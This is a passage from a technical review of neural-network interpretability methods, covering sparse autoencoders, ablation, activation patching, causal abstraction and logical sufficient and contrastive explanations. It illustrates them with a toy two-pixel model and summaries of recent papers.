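The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large entries, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Training uses no labels and no list of properties.

### Three features from two neurons

The hidden layer of the two-pixel models has two neurons, brightness and contrast. Suppose the training set consists of three pictures: one with only the left pixel light, one with only the right pixel light and one with both. An autoencoder with the three directions (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) and (1, 0) can rebuild all three exactly, with this encoder:

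z₁ = max(0, 1.414h₁₂), z₂ = max(0, −1.414h₁₂), z₃ = max(0, 2h₁₁ − 2)

where h₁₁ is brightness and h₁₂ is contrast.

| Picture | Activations | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.414 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For the first picture, the decoder computes 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707), which is (1, 1). The brightness neuron is active for all three pictures, but each dictionary feature is active for only one and is easy to name: "only left", "only right" and "both".

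A dictionary with separate directions for brightness, positive contrast and negative contrast would also rebuild the activations exactly, but it would need two active features for each of the first two pictures. Its feature values would add up to 6 over the three pictures, compared with 4.83 here. The loss is therefore lower with "only left" and "only right", although Model A uses brightness and Model B uses contrast. The third direction, (1, 0), points towards brightness, but z₃ doesn't measure brightness, because it stays at zero for two pictures whose brightness is 1. An autoencoder finds a compact description of the activations, and the properties in that description may not be the ones the model relies on. The two models get the same dictionary because they have the same hidden layer.

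### Names from examples

A dictionary feature is at first identified only by its number in a list. To work out what it represents in an image network, researchers usually look at the pictures or crops that activate it most. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) automates this step for CLIP. Because CLIP represents words as well as pictures, the method can name each feature using CLIP's representations of a large vocabulary.

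When the model being studied is a language model, another language model usually names its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it which ones did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that it captures what the feature does in the network.

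### Same data, different features

Training the autoencoder again produces a partly different dictionary, which suggests that the dictionary is not the network's own list of properties. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in another and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, a language model, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, autoencoders with 32,000 features shared 42 percent.

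Features without a match in another run had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to explain, so a single run misses properties that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of them, and about 10 percent in 5 percent or fewer. Removing unstable features did less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for how rarely they are active. Many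 unstable features responded to fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

The directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations. This can happen in the two-pixel layer too, where brightness and contrast describe the same plane as "only left" and "only right", with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and rebuilt the activations almost as well.

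Their more lenient matching rule may explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's result, as may the smaller model and dictionary. The rule compares only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. Directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.707, so the rule would count "brightness" and "only left" as the same feature. Different features are much less likely to be this close by chance in a GPT-2 layer, which has hundreds of neurons, but a match at this threshold doesn't establish that two features do the same thing.

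Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly in two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from the activations of every image patch, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the network's output. Then Li did the same with the feature's partner from another seed, which gave a change δ′, and counted the two as equivalent if

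Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over a set of new images. Depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary, between 12 and 70 percent of the pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features.

The agreement is real but far from complete. A rule based on directions made few errors, but it accepted only very similar directions, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. The autoencoders trained on only 4,000 images, and a larger collection might raise the share, since Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable features with longer training. DINOv2 and SigLIP output general descriptions of an image, so the test doesn't show whether any of the features affects a particular decision.

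### Clear names for random networks

The outline of a bird remained visible in saliency maps after researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. Interpretability scores can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared.

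Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve this pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word and a language model can name it. The features did differ in a way that the standard score doesn't measure. In random networks they tended to respond to one word or a few, while in trained networks they became less tied to single words in later layers.

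Recurrence across seeds does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high interpretability scores. So a feature that recurs and is easy to name is better evidence of something the network has learned than one that is only easy to name.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they trained the autoencoder but kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On activations from a language model, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

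A cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so these dictionaries were not entirely random. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations much less accurately. The results are still a serious problem for the usual measures, which barely distinguish a dictionary that was free to learn from one whose directions could not move far. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment on the method itself.

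### Simple probes do better at detection

A dictionary that contains the right properties should make them easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on the dictionary features that differed most between the two answers. They then compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe), applied directly to the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B.

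To imitate a researcher's choice, they used one set of examples to pick the best method for each task and another to measure its performance. When they added the autoencoder probes to the options, the probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. The probes did not help on average when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

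A second evaluation, with 500 concepts, also found that simple methods beat autoencoders, both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoder research a lower priority because of such results.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start from a known concept. Someone who wants to detect basketball players can label examples and train a probe, and the rebuilt activations can't contain more information about basketball than the originals. They see autoencoders as useful for finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. A probe can't find these without a list of candidates, which an autoencoder provides. The researcher can then check which features correlate with more clicks.

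This reply explains why probes win when examples are plentiful, but it doesn't fully explain the results with few examples, where a ready-made feature for the right property should have helped. Either the dictionaries often lacked such a feature, or there were too few examples to identify it. Peng and colleagues also cite newer work in which autoencoders do better with known concepts, so the comparison may still change.

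### What a discovered list adds

The critics and defenders cited here disagree about how useful autoencoders are, but both give little support to treating one dictionary as the set of features the network itself uses. They still disagree about how much of a dictionary reflects what the network has learned. Tests that compare seeds and random networks are better suited to settling that question than interpretability scores are.

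A method that suggests properties gives someone auditing a classifier more candidates to test. Jerseys and ski pants are familiar things, but it was hard to know that they were worth testing. An auditor working from a list drawn up in advance would have tested the ball in basketball pictures instead. Once a method has suggested a property, the auditor can check it by editing images, for example by removing the jerseys from those pictures and leaving everything else in place.

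The discovered list also has gaps. Cirillo and colleagues warn that a dictionary may not contain the concept one is looking for, a particular problem for anyone trying to find and remove a bias. Korznikov and colleagues tested how large the gaps can be by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent, although all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. An autoencoder is therefore likely to find a jersey that appears in nearly every basketball picture, but it could easily miss a pacemaker that appears in a small share of chest X-rays, even if the network relies on it.

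## How can one tell that a model uses a property it encodes?

Researchers can test whether a network relies on the jerseys in basketball photographs by editing the jerseys out and checking whether the output changes. They can also leave the photographs alone and change the network's internal state instead.

### Switching parts off

Ablation replaces the activations of one component, such as a neuron or layer, with values that carry no information about the input, and then runs the rest of the network. Two common replacements are zero and the component's average over a dataset. In the two-pixel models, the picture (1, 0) has the hidden state (1, 1). Setting the brightness entry to zero gives (0, 1), so Model A's output falls from 1 to 0 and Model B's stays at 1. This correctly identifies A as the model that uses brightness.

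Setting a property to zero does not always reveal whether a model uses it, though. The picture (1, 1) already has a contrast of 0, so setting its contrast to zero changes nothing, and Model B appears not to use contrast. Using the average has the same weakness when it is close to the value it replaces. Large networks can also compensate for an ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that normally inactive backup components may take over when researchers disable another part. An ablation that changes the output is therefore better evidence than one that leaves it unchanged.

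### Erasing a property

Ablating whole neurons also removes whatever else they carry. Concept erasure removes only the direction that stands for a property such as "striped". If v is a concept vector of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

A linear probe along v then gives the same value for every picture. Kim and colleagues similarly subtracted the linear traces of a patient's sex from the activations of chest X-ray models.

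In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier used erasure on the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the direction that the probe used. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until linear probes could no longer read the property. They measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words and compared this with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

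Erasure depends on the right direction. In the TCAV example, the badly chosen bright pictures gave the vector (0.707, 0.707) for "brightness". For the picture (1, 0), erasing along that vector turns the hidden state (1, 1) into (0, 0). Both models' outputs fall to 0, so both models seem to use brightness.

### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the value from a run on another input. The table shows the results of running the two-pixel models on (1, 0) with entries copied from the run on (1, 1).

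| Copied from (1, 1) | Hidden state | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Contrast | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The two pictures differ in brightness and contrast, but patching copies only one property at a time. Copying the brightness changes only A's output, and copying the contrast changes only B's.

In a real network, it is easier to copy the activations of a whole component. Cirillo and colleagues used a vision transformer that recognises sounds from spectrograms, which are images showing a sound's energy at each pitch over time. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the activations of the first transformer block's feed-forward module with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. This module is a small network that processes each image patch separately. The score for "vacuum cleaner"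 rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Copying the activations of the second or third feed-forward module also changed the prediction.

Copying a module's state locates information the network uses, but it doesn't identify the property. The copied module may encode the pitch of the motor, the steadiness of the noise and many other properties. To test one of these, a researcher has to copy a smaller part of the state, such as a single direction, and needs a reason to think that this direction represents the property.

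Patching every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often use an estimate called attribution patching:

change in score ≈ ∂S/∂h · (h_source − h)

Here h is the state in the run researchers want to alter, and h_source is the state in the other run. One backward pass gives the gradient for all components at once. The estimate resembles TCAV's derivative, but multiplies the gradient by the difference between two real states. It can fail where the network is not linear. In the earlier Irish setter example, it would miss the effect of a spaniel's snout for the same reason TCAV would, while full patching would detect that effect.

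### Channels for the black widow

Patching requires choosing what to copy. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for candidates using neurons' contributions to the output as well as their activations. A simple measure of a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. At (1, 0), the activations are (1, 1) in both two-pixel models, but the contributions are (1, 0) in Model A and (0, 1) in Model B.

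Melander and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients to compute how much each filter in a ResNet50 network contributed to the highest-scoring label on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they added up each filter's contributions over all positions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting numbers, one per filter. Each of the autoencoder's directions, which they call a mode, is a group of filters that tend to contribute to the output together.

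To test the modes, they found the ones that best matched a label and ablated the filters with the largest weights in them. For "black widow", ablating 2 percent of the filters greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other labels. When they kept only the selected filters, the network could recognise black widows accurately but not other classes. Across all 1,000 labels, modes based on contributions identified the necessary filters more reliably than modes based on activations.

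The effects were weaker in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of that network, ablating the units that activation-based modes linked to a label hurt performance on other labels more than on that one. Some units that are very active for a label may therefore make the model less likely to predict it, which a list of active features would not reveal.

The ablations are good evidence that ResNet50 needs these filters to recognise black widows, but weaker evidence about which property of the spider matters, because Melander and colleagues chose the modes by their correlation with a label. Melander and colleagues also mapped the pixels that act through a mode. For two modes linked to "violin", the maps highlighted shiny wood and hands in photographs of several classes. But "shiny wood" is a person's description of a map, and removing the filters doesn't test whether the wood or the shine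 matters.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph follows contributions through several steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. One example traces how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million dictionary features. They then drew a graph for a single prompt, with an arrow from one feature to another if the first contributes directly to the second. In this graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the idea of a capital, led to features that make the model write "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

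The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because an intervention that merely damaged the model would have been unlikely to produce the specific answer that the explanation predicted.

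Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some intervention experiments of this kind multiply feature values by as much as 15, which may push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

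### Checking a simple model against the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small model of what a network does, such as "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin", is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability research that guards against "just-so" stories unconnected to a network's internal workings.

The simple model consists of named variables and rules for computing each one from others. A mapping links each variable to part of the network's state. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on both give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

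τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. ω translates i into an intervention on the simple model, and τ translates the network's states into values of the named variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the altered simple model.

Suppose a simple model has one intermediate variable, brightness, and outputs its value. We link brightness to the first hidden entry of each two-pixel model. For the picture (1, 0), setting brightness to 2 makes the simple model output 2. Setting the first hidden entry to 2 makes Model A output 2 and Model B output 1, so the simple model fits A but not B.

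Geiger and colleagues discuss a more demanding case, in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. A natural simple model has one variable for whether the objects in the first pair are the same and another for the second pair, and compares them. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is "yes". If we set the second variable to "different", the simple model answers "no". The network passes this test if its answer also changes to "no" when we replace the part of its state that corresponds to the second variable with that part from a run where the second pair is two different faces.

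In a network trained on this task, earlier work found no groups of neurons that passed such tests, but after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, it found parts that did. The usual way to find the rotation is distributed alignment search (DAS), which leaves the network unchanged and trains the rotation so that patching the chosen directions gives the outputs the simple model predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches for which the network and the simple model agree.

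### States that no picture produces

Patching can create combinations of hidden values that never occur naturally. Suppose pixels can only be 0 or 1. The four possible pictures then have hidden states (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Copying the brightness of the picture (1, 1) into the run on the picture (1, 0) gives the hidden state (2, 1), which would need a left pixel of 1.5 and a right pixel of 0.5.

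Models A and B still respond correctly to this state, but a slightly different model may not. Let Model E output

contrast + max(0, brightness + contrast − 2)

Brightness plus contrast is twice the left pixel, so it never exceeds 2, and the second term is zero for all four pictures. Model E therefore gives the same output as Model B for every real picture. At the impossible state (2, 1), the second term is 1, so the patch changes E's output from 1 to 2. This suggests that E relies on brightness, although brightness makes no difference to E's output for any real picture.

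Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and the second from its highest, the patched state is r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent farther than the edge. They prove that copying coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found divergent states in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoders, and a method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations.

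Many of these states do no harm. Model B multiplies brightness by zero, so an impossible brightness can't affect its output. In general, divergence is harmless for a claim about the output if later layers don't use the unusual part of the state. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't, as in Model E. The effect may also be absent on the inputs a researcher tests and appear only on others.

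Their proposed remedy adds a penalty while DAS learns its directions. For each patch, it penalises patched states that are far from the average of natural states that already have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone lowered a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The directions it found also worked better on classes DAS had not seen in training.

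The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart. The penalty also needs natural states to average. With pixels of 0 or 1, no picture has a brightness of 2 and a contrast of 1, so there are no such states to average. In this small example, a better choice of pictures solves the problem. Copying the brightness of (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) gives (2, 0), a natural state. Model A's output rises from 0 to 2, and the outputs of B and E stay at 0.

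### When a part does more than the whole

Copying a single direction carries a further risk. Let pixels take larger values again, and compare the pictures (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their hidden states are (1, 1) and (3, 1), so they differ only in brightness. If we run Model B on (1, 0) and copy the whole state from (2, 1), the output stays at 1, as it should. Now we copy only along a direction v:

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v)v

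With v = (0.707, 0.707), the new state is (2, 2) and B's output rises to 2. A researcher who assumed v was the brightness direction would conclude that B uses brightness.

Makelov and colleagues explain how this illusion arises. The direction combines brightness and contrast. Brightness differs between the pictures but has no effect on B's output. Contrast affects the output but is dormant in this comparison because it is the same in both pictures. Patching along the mixed direction turns the difference in brightness into a change in contrast.

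They found the same effect in GPT-2. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". To make the model prefer "John", they copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. Earlier research had found that the feed-forward module in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Copying all of the module's activations increased the model's preference for "Mary" by 8 percent, but copying only one direction that DAS had found inside the module reduced it by 46.7 percent.

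To check whether the direction was real, they removed the part of it that the next computation ignores. This makes little difference if the network itself uses the direction, but here the effect dropped to 13.5 percent. They also tried DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every module in a transformer adds its output. The direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model now favoured "John" on average, and by 127.5 percent after the same check. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching along directions, but they want more evidence than a change in the output.

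In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway account of the illusion, and offer a more general explanation. If we split a state into parts along directions at right angles, the effects of copying each part add up, approximately, to the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, copying the part along (0.707, 0.707) raises Model B's output by 1, and copying the part along (0.707, −0.707) lowers it by 1, so copying the whole state has no effect.

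DAS usually learns its directions with a loss that rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select these exaggerated parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in the last internal state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In a small language model judging film reviews, a direction learned by DAS changed the answer three times as much as replacing the input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximising the direction's effect, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

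Their comparison is useful because copying the whole state requires no training and so can't exaggerate the effect in this way. Even in GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7 percent against 123.6. The direction may still be the right one, since it passed the other check, but part of its measured effect probably comes from how DAS chose it.

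### Mappings that fit almost anything

Even a perfect match between a simple model and a network may mean little if the mapping between them is free to take any form. Consider a simple model that computes brightness and then subtracts twice the right pixel. It gives the same output as Model B for every picture, because

(p1 + p2) − 2p2 = p1 − p2

We can describe B's hidden state by two numbers, brightness and the right pixel, which is (brightness − contrast)/2. We then copy the brightness of (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) and keep the right pixel at 0. A brightness of 2 with a right pixel of 0 means the contrast is also 2, so B's output moves from 1 to 2. The simple model predicts this change, so Model B uses brightness under this mapping.

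The rotations that DAS allows would exclude this mapping, because its two directions are not at right angles, but the definition of causal abstraction permits it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, go much further. They prove that if mappings can take any one-to-one form, every simple model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof requires fairly mild conditions: each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output, the network must have enough neurons to hold the simple model's variables, and the possible inputs must be countable, as digital images and text are.

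They also tested how easy such mappings are to learn, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of sentences about two people. Their simple model had one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's progress during training much more closely.

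Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information. A popular assumption is that the mappings are linear. Their results give some reason to prefer it, but they say they can't justify it formally. The assumption also fails in some small networks. Geiger and colleagues mention recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, that store repeated symbols non-linearly.

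### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that the theory is empty. A complicated mapping still shows, at least in principle, how to control the network through the simple model's variables. They think this is enough to say that the network implements the simple model, but not that the simple model explains what the network does.

A good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose we explain how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces with a simple model: the child judges whether the two items in each pair are the same. The child should then also manage the task with arrows pointing up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, the simple model did not describe a general ability. Similarly, a mapping between a simple model and a network should still work for inputs that were not used to find it.

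Evidence from Sutter and colleagues partly supports this defence. Their flexible mappings failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. But the mappings for random networks had passed an easier test, which used new sentences with familiar names. Testing a mapping on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough, and a researcher has to vary something that the mapping could have memorised.

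Prediction can't settle every case either. "Brightness minus twice the right pixel" describes Model B correctly for all possible pictures, so no new picture can contradict it. "Contrast" is a simpler description, and Geiger and colleagues give simplicity some weight because simple algorithms tend to generalise. They offer no fixed rule for which mappings to allow, and expect the answer to depend on the kind of system and the task.

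Changing brightness alone also means something different in each of the two descriptions of Model B. It doesn't affect the output if contrast stays fixed, but it does if the right pixel stays fixed. So anyone who asks whether a model relies on a property has to say which other properties stay fixed.

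## Can a decision be tied to named properties by construction or by proof?

To be sure what a decision depends on, we can fix some of the inputs and check whether the decision stays the same for every possible value of the others. If it does, we have proved that the fixed inputs guarantee the decision. We can also build a model that must first compute named properties and can base its decision only on those.

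### Pixels that guarantee a decision

A sufficient set is a group of inputs that guarantees the decision once we fix their values, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive set is a group of inputs whose change can alter the decision while the others keep their values. If a model M gives the decision k for an input x, then a set S is

sufficient if M(x′) = k for every input x′ that matches x on S

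contrastive if M(x′) ≠ k for some input x′ that matches x everywhere outside S

Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. Minimal sufficient sets are also known as abductive explanations.

In the two-pixel example, let each pixel be 0 or 1, and let the decision be "yes" if the output is at least 1. The decision at (1, 0) is "yes" for both models. If we fix the left pixel at 1, Model A outputs 1 or 2 depending on the right pixel, so the decision stays "yes" and the left pixel alone is sufficient. Model B's output falls to 0 when the right pixel changes to 1, so for Model B only the two pixels together are sufficient.

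| | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (brightness) | {p1} | {p1} |
| Model B (contrast) | {p1, p2} | {p1}, {p2} |

Every sufficient set shares at least one input with every contrastive set, because otherwise changing only inputs outside the sufficient set could change the decision. Search algorithms use this relationship to find both kinds of set together.

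The sets distinguish the two models at (1, 0), where gradient times input did not. But they still consist of pixels, not brightness or contrast. A third model that outputs only the left pixel's value would have the same sets as Model A for this picture, even though it doesn't use the right pixel.

### Ten trees as one formula

Proofs of this kind are easiest for models built from simple rules. Morales and colleagues used a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is this value above 0.3?". Their forest had ten trees, up to ten levels deep, and classified breast masses from 30 measurements. Because every question has a yes-or-no answer, a logical formula can express the whole forest exactly.

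A program called a solver then checks whether any input within a small distance of one patient's data would get a different label. If it proves that none would, the search increases the distance by 1 percent and the solver checks again. The first input it finds is therefore nearly the closest one that changes the decision. For one mass, that input differed in seven measurements. These seven form a contrastive set, but it may not be minimal, because the search minimises the distance rather than the number of measurements changed.

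LIME and SHAP rank the measurements by importance, but don't show how far a value would have to move to change the prediction. Both gave high ranks to two measurements of concave points on the mass's outline. The logical analysis also showed that very small changes to these could overturn many correct predictions, while a third measurement, "worst concavity", could usually change more before the prediction did. Morales and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees such a narrow margin might repeat the test.

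The solver covers every input within the distance, including kinds of patient who never appeared in the data, so finding no counterexample is a proof. For the same reason, the nearest counterexample may describe an impossible patient. For example, the program has no rule against changing a patient's age.

### Hundreds of pixels

Exact proofs quickly become too slow for neural networks. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use a faster, more conservative calculation. They start with all the pixels fixed and look for ones they can release without changing the decision. FAME calculates an upper limit on how much a whole group of pixels could help any competing label, and releases the group if the current label would still win. It checks pixels in groups because two pixels can be harmless separately but change the decision together.

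For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, FAME followed by an exact solver left an average of 114 of the 784 pixels fixed and took 34 seconds per picture, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the best earlier method. For traffic signs, about 322 pixels remained fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first explanations of this kind for a small ResNet.

The guarantee is narrower than in the two-pixel example. It covers only changes of at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, so a released pixel might still matter if it changed from black to white. A set of 322 pixels is also a kind of saliency map, so the location objection applies to it.

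### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use concepts instead of pixels. They split a classifier into an encoder, which turns a picture into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into a label. They then look for minimal sets of concepts in the activations.

The method starts with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, such as "harbour" or "forest". CLIP's text encoder converts several captions for each word into vectors, which are averaged to get a concept vector. This requires no labelled pictures. Because CLIP and the classifier have different activations, the method also fits one linear formula to translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's and another to translate them back.

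The test for a set of concepts translates a picture's activations into CLIP activations, erases the chosen concepts, translates the result back and runs the model's head on it. The paper's own erasure method makes the smallest change that reduces the erased concepts to zero without changing the strength of the others. A set is sufficient if the label stays the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased, and contrastive if erasing the set itself changes the label.

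In the two-pixel models at (1, 0), erasing contrast changes the answer to "no" only in Model B, and erasing brightness does so only in Model A. The only minimal sufficient set is {brightness} for A and {contrast} for B, so this time the sets contain the property each model uses. However, the test uses hidden states that no picture with pixels of 0 or 1 could produce, so it can mislead in the same way as patching.

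With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to check. One search therefore checks only sets of one or two concepts. Another uses the link between sufficient and contrastive sets. A third tests the sets found for one picture on similar pictures. Canizales and colleagues then count how often each set recurs in a group of pictures that the network treats alike, such as all the trucks it fails to recognise.

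### Ships, harbours and sausages

The experiments tested five classifiers, based on CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, on everyday photographs and satellite images. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction in some photographs of ships, as was "forest" in some photographs of deer. These results suggest that the networks can recognise an object from its surroundings.

Most pictures had very many explanations. For cars that a ResNet18 network classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 contrastive sets per picture. But in each of the four groups of pictures that the paper examines most closely, five or fewer sets covered every picture with at least one erasure method. Sets with one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than larger sets.

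Some of the common sets were strange. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the top explanations for fields of annual crops, and one set for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The network may be responding to something odd in these pictures, or the vector for "sausage" may represent something other than sausages. Irrelevant concepts were most common for VGG19, and Canizales and colleagues think the cause for that network may be the translation to CLIP rather than the network itself.

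### How strong the guarantee is

A set of concepts is sufficient in the full sense only if the label stays the same for every combination of the other concepts. For a set of 10 out of 300 concepts, that means checking 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues check only the one in which all the other concepts are erased. This is enough if the head is monotonic, which means that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label.

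They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to common sufficient sets. The label stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1 percent of the checks, depending on the network and the group of pictures. The sufficient sets therefore come close to a guarantee for some groups but are much less reliable for others.

Contrastive sets depend less on the assumption. If erasing "harbour" changes the label, that result alone proves that the set is contrastive. Canizales and colleagues also prove that the definition of a minimal contrastive set doesn't need the assumption. Their faster searches still partly depend on it, because they shrink a set by removing one concept at a time. Without the assumption, a smaller contrastive set might appear only after removing two concepts together.

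Both results concern erasing certain directions from the activations, and neither proves that the direction called "harbour" stands for harbours rather than water or cranes. The choice of erasure method also matters. One of the three methods changed VGG19's activations so much that the label often changed before any concept had been erased, and the researchers had to drop it for that network.

### Concepts before labels

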